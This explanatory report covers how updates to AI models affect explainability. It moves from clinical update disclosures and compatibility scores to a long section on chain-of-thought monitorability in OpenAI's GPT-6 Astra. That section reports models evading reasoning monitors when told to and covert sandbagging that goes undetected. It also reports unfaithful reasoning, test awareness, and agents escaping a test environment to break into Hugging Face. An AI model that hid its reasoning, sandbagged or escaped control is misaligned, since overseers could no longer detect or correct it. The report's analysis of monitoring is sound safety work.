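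They recognise that too many disclosures would overwhelm clinicians, and they intend the threshold and the short banner to prevent this. But these measures only limit the burden from a single model. If a hospital had 20 models and each had four disclosed updates a year, staff would see 80 banners a year, on top of the drug-safety and monitoring alerts they already often override.

The framework is a proposal that nobody has tested in a hospital. Ferrario and Hatherley list better dimensions, distances and thresholds as future work, along with tests of how different disclosures affect people's use of a system. A hospital group could begin by showing the banner at half its sites after an update and comparing how often doctors at sites with and without it accept wrong recommendations for the affected patients.

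### Whether users notice, and whether a notice helps

Disclosing updates matters more if users can't detect them on their own. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether 252 people could detect model changes while using facial recognition to identify portraits from the American Civil War. Each person completed eight searches. For each search, the researchers randomly chose either a 2017 model or a more accurate 2021 model, and afterwards asked whether the model had changed since the previous search.

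Participants judged correctly whether the model had changed 48.9 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They reported a change in 57 per cent of the cases where the model had changed and in 62 per cent of those where it had not, even though the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20. However, they were new to the task and usually had a different portrait each time, which could itself explain a difference in results. Staff who have used one model for months might do better.

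The better model also helped participants less than its own performance would suggest. Its recall, the share of true matches it found, was 76 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the old model, but the participants' recall rose only from 56 to 63 per cent, and their precision hardly changed.

In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo-identification website that a new model was available, without saying how it differed, and let them switch between the two. Most preferred the new one, but they had to guess what had changed and developed conflicting theories. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

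Telling users about an update may also affect their trust more than their understanding. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another in which merely announcing an update helped restore trust after failures. Restoring trust helps users only if the update fixed the fault that caused those failures.

Acknowledging a notice doesn't prove that a user's expectations have changed. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people learned after each of 30 tasks whether an AI's answer had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of cases, they didn't change their estimate. Some of this is reasonable. Someone who expects 70 per cent accuracy, and gives that expectation the weight of ten past answers, should raise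 it only to about 73 per cent after one more correct answer, and may not bother to move the slider. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that nothing was learned. The experiment also tested reactions to single answers, and an announced update might make people reconsider more.

### Updates that preserve what users have learned

A provider can also try to make updates that need less explaining. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced update compatibility, scored as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In tests on three high-stakes tasks, ordinary training did not produce compatible updates, so they proposed penalizing errors during training that the old version did not make.

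The penalty usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Suppose the old version is right for 850 of 1,000 patients, and a provider can choose between two updates.

| | Free update | Compatible update |
|---|---|---|
| Old correct answers kept | 800 of 850 | 840 of 850 |
| Old errors fixed | 80 of 150 | 25 of 150 |
| Compatibility score | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 86.5% |

This example assumes that doctors have learned to catch 60 per cent of the old version's errors but at first catch none of the errors an update introduces. Before the update, they miss 60 errors per 1,000 patients. Just after the free update, they miss 28 of the 70 remaining old errors and all 50 new ones, for a total of 78. With the compatible update, they miss 50 old errors and 10 new ones, for a total of 60. Doctors therefore miss more errors at first with the free update, even though it is the more accurate model.

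Once the doctors catch 60 per cent of all errors again, they miss 48 per 1,000 patients with the free update and 54 with the compatible one. The free update therefore leads to 18 more missed errors per 1,000 patients while doctors are adjusting, and six fewer afterwards. It is better overall only if more than three times as many patients arrive after the adjustment as during it, assuming that doctors don't overrule answers that the update has corrected. If a clear disclosure shortened the adjustment, the case for the free update would be stronger. If the provider retrains every month, the next update may arrive before the later reduction in missed errors has made up for the initial increase.

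Later work has reduced this trade-off without removing it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, but in one test the average effect on the trade-off ranged from a 6 per cent loss to a 10 per cent gain across eight variants. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image models that must learn new categories. Protecting the old categories reduced new errors on them but could make the model worse at the new categories, so the researchers added a second model to teach it those.

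*MUSCLE* (2024) shows that an overall score can hide new errors. In one multiple-choice test, replacing a language model with its successor raised accuracy only from 72.7 to 72.9 per cent, but about 10 per cent of answers went from right to wrong. Training the new model for compatibility with the old one cut that share to about 6 per cent and raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent. For another pair of models, the same training slightly increased the number of new errors. The problem was generally worst when the new model was only a little better than the old one, which is when an organisation has the least reason to update.

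*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that works in general for predicting which individual answers will get worse after an update, which makes it hard for a provider to warn users about only those answers. Running the old and new versions side by side for a while would at least reveal every case in which their answers differ.

Compatibility scores also require correct answers to compare with, and Hatherley points out that doctors have no universally agreed test for sepsis. Measuring how often both versions give the same output doesn't require correct answers, but it counts a corrected error as a disagreement. Neither measure covers the reasons for a decision, so the two versions of the credit model could score close to 1 on both even if the bank had to give many refused applicants a new explanation.

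## Language models whose written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

The credit and hospital models have a fixed list of inputs, so an analyst can compare an input's attributions from month to month. A language model reads and writes text instead. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use a second model to check that reasoning for signs of misconduct. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, released a model whose reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's, although it was more capable and seemed to behave better.

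### From attributions to written reasoning

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether an applicant's file meets the bank's lending policy. The file and policy together contain 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the answer contains 400. The model calculates each token of the answer separately, so a full set of attributions for the prompt would contain one number for each pair of prompt and answer tokens, or 400,000 numbers for one applicant.

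The bank couldn't sensibly average these numbers across applicants either. Income is always the same column in a credit model, but the 200th token might be part of a salary in one file and part of an address in the next. Single tokens are also poor explanations. In "did not miss a payment", the word "not" may have a large attribution, but a loan officer learns nothing from seeing it at the top of a list.

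A model's written reasoning, called the chain of thought, is much easier to read than its internal calculations. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why it may also be informative. The first is necessity, meaning that some reasoning has to be written down. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, the calculation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. The model can feed a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as text, so a long enough calculation has to go through the chain of thought. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out reasoning even when they don't need to. Propensity is a weaker basis for monitoring because further training may remove it.

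Neither reason guarantees that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. The bank's model could write that it recommended refusal because of high debts when the deciding factor was the applicant's address. This is a loss of faithfulness, one of the three checks for explainability regression.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, sets a more practical standard, defining monitorability as how well a monitor can detect a chosen property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating on a task, from the model's reasoning. A monitor can fail because the relevant information is missing or because the monitor cannot understand what is there. The reasoning need not include every step, however. If a model skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication, any competent monitor can fill it in.

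### Scoring monitorability

OpenAI uses three kinds of test. In an outcome test, the monitor predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats. In a process test, it identifies the steps the model took, such as the theorems behind a proof. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.

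For an outcome test, the score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 tasks. A monitor that catches 40 of the 50 (0.8) and clears 855 of the other 950 (0.9) scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags nothing would score zero, even though it would be right 95 per cent of the time. One that flags everything would also score zero. Flagging half of the tasks at random scores 0.25, so a low positive score may be no better than guessing.

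The score does not measure how much work the alarms create. If only one task in 1,000 involves cheating, the same monitor raises about 100 false alarms for each real case. Korbak and colleagues note that such a monitor can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a simple response, such as asking the model to try again.

Intervention tests are more vulnerable to noise. If a model chooses answer C in 20 per cent of attempts without a hint and in 60 per cent with it, the hint has an effect of 40 percentage points and accounts for about two-thirds of the C answers in the attempts with the hint. When a hint has no real effect on a question, chance alone will still produce a positive difference about half the time, and the monitor's score is then lowered for missing an influence that never existed.

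Guan and colleagues now split the 30 answers they collect under each condition. They use 18 to check whether the effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, a check that about 2.5 per cent of questions with no effect should pass. They use the other 12 to calculate the score, and report no result if fewer than a tenth of the questions pass the check. This change removed a false alarm from their own results. During one training run, monitorability had seemed to fall in a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) because the hints had largely stopped causing the model to underperform, which left the monitor little to detect.

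*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a simpler early warning, based on whether a person can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer (coverage). The measure does not test for deliberate concealment or for reasoning that looks complete but is not the model's real reasoning.

### A proposal to act on the measurement

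Korbak and colleagues expected monitorability to be fragile. A model's reasoning could drift away from readable English if training rewards only correct answers. Rewarding the reasoning for looking good could teach the model to leave out whatever looks bad. New designs could also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

They therefore recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports for new models), and consider them when making decisions about training and deployment. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They did not propose a fixed minimum, and accepted that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour. Their proposal includes a measurement and some possible responses, but it would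 also need a threshold and a named owner to be a governance signal.

OpenAI adopted the first two recommendations. It added monitorability results to the system cards of several existing models and released most of its tests for other developers to use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses these tests to compare a model called Beam with another developer's model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

OpenAI also began to measure controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning, such as using only lowercase. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that none of 13 models complied more than 15.4 per cent of the time. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk at that point.

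### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The table shows results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), including some from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

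| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Score on HealthBench Professional, a medical test | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| Flags for serious misconduct in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Instructions about reasoning followed, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about reasoning followed, AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Human working time of maths problems solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
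| Sandbagging detected from the reasoning alone, when told to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

OpenAI compared three monitors in the ordinary tests, where nobody encouraged the model to evade monitoring. The monitor that read only the reasoning and the one that read everything, including the model's actions, both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. The monitor that read only the actions did better on Astra, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them.

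Most of the loss came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length. That comparison helps diagnose the problem but understates its practical effect. Suppose that, for both the old model and the new one, a monitor catches 40 per cent of misconduct when the reasoning is short and 90 per cent when it is long. If the old model writes long reasoning in 80 per cent of cases and the new one in 30 per cent, detection falls from 80 to 55 per cent, but a comparison at equal length would show no change.

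In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The gap in this test persisted even when the reasoning was long, so length does not fully explain it. This test is probably the clearest example here of explanations getting worse while performance improves, and measuring medical accuracy alone could have missed the problem.

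In the adversarial tests, the model sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to avoid detection. Monitors that also had access to its actions performed much better, and in a test of sabotage, a specialised monitor with access to everything caught almost every attempt. Sandbagging was harder to catch because deliberate mistakes look much like accidental ones. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect covert sandbagging reliably.

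OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning in unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. But that group of tasks has grown considerably, according to AISI's figures. AISI warned that its estimate for Astra might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. AISI also did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

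### Halting a release or adding safeguards

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. It extended its misconduct monitoring, which covers both reasoning and actions, to all external use in which the model operates tools. It also began to investigate the cause of the decline and alternatives such as monitoring a model's internal activity. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not specify the limit.

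Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports some evidence that such safeguards work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When OpenAI replayed the records through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This evidence is limited because the engineers already knew what had happened, and the agents were not using Astra's improved ability to control its reasoning.

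*Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026), published the day before the release, described making models harder to monitor as crossing a safety red line. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers a related concern about Astra's looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

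The evidence OpenAI used to justify the release also has a weakness. OpenAI identified misconduct in the simulated coding tasks by judging the model's reasoning, which had become less informative. Flags fell from 73 to 34, but a 53 per cent fall in the monitor's detection rate would have produced the same drop even if the model's behaviour had not changed. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because in a separate test of what models do after meeting a warning or restriction, the share of attempts to work around it fell from 64 to 19 per cent.

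But Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples at the two highest effort settings. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence either way. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the better behaviour may be a warning sign.

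OpenAI's strongest reply is that evasion occurred mostly when researchers asked for it, and that a well-behaved model with imperfect monitoring is safer than a badly behaved model that is easy to monitor. The second point is true, but a developer needs some form of monitoring to know which kind of model it has. The case for a release is therefore stronger where actions alone reveal the harm, such as deleting a customer's files, than in work such as safety research, where a deliberate error looks the same as an accidental one without the reasoning. A developer could release a model only for work where its actions would reveal the harm.

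The decline may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better text prediction and some design changes improve models' ability to reason without written steps, while some kinds of training can increase controllability. It concludes that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that such monitoring will very probably be unable to serve its present purpose in a year. However, controllability is an imperfect guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relation between the two depends on the instruction and the test.

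Because monitorability is expected to decline, setting a limit in advance matters more than the verdict on Astra. A developer could decide before training to bar a model from safety research, and to require an outside assessor to review its release, if a monitor with full access detects less than 80 per cent of sandbagging at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, but does not attribute that decision to monitorability. Thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will now assess from inside OpenAI whether the company could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards.

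### Changes in hosted models

Most organisations that use a language model reach it through the provider's servers and cannot run these tests themselves. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) warns that a product's behaviour can change even if its code stays the same, because the provider releases a new version of the model or somebody edits the prompt template or the documents the model consults. The way people interact with a model can also change, which Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) call "prompt drift" in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*.

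In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed that ChatGPT's answers to the same questions had changed within a few months. Those models are now of historical interest, but one model name can still cover several versions. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Updates can also make some behaviours more common and others less common. Astra received fewer misconduct flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials.

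Zhou recommends a "golden" set of fixed questions with agreed answers, and a dashboard that tracks the results. Suppose the bank uses a language model to write refusal letters. The April 2026 guidance for US banks excludes generative AI, so the bank has to design its own check. It stores 200 applicants' files, and its compliance staff agree on the correct reasons for each. Before an update, the model gives the right reasons in 180 letters. Afterwards, it gets 20 of those wrong and corrects six of its earlier errors, so accuracy falls from 90 to 83 per cent. If the update had no overall effect on accuracy, the 26 changes should split about evenly between new errors and corrections, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The bank should keep the old version, if the provider still offers it, and investigate.

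The bank should run the set both on a schedule and before announced updates, since it may not hear about every change. It must also keep its own settings fixed. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results after finding a misconfiguration in its test, and such an error could easily be mistaken for drift.

Deployers need to monitor a model's explanations separately from its accuracy. During AISI's tests of Astra, the summaries of the model's reasoning that users normally receive were missing in up to 80 per cent of cases on long simulated cyber tasks. A deployer that relied on those summaries for oversight could lose them while still receiving answers as usual, and an accuracy test would not detect the loss.

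A fixed test set cannot detect prompt drift, because its questions never change. If loan officers start pasting whole email threads into the prompt, the model may begin to mix up two applicants while still passing all 200 tests. The bank also needs to grade a random sample of recent letters each month. If scores fall on the sample but not on the fixed set, the likely cause is a change in what people ask, and the bank should add some of the new prompts to the set.
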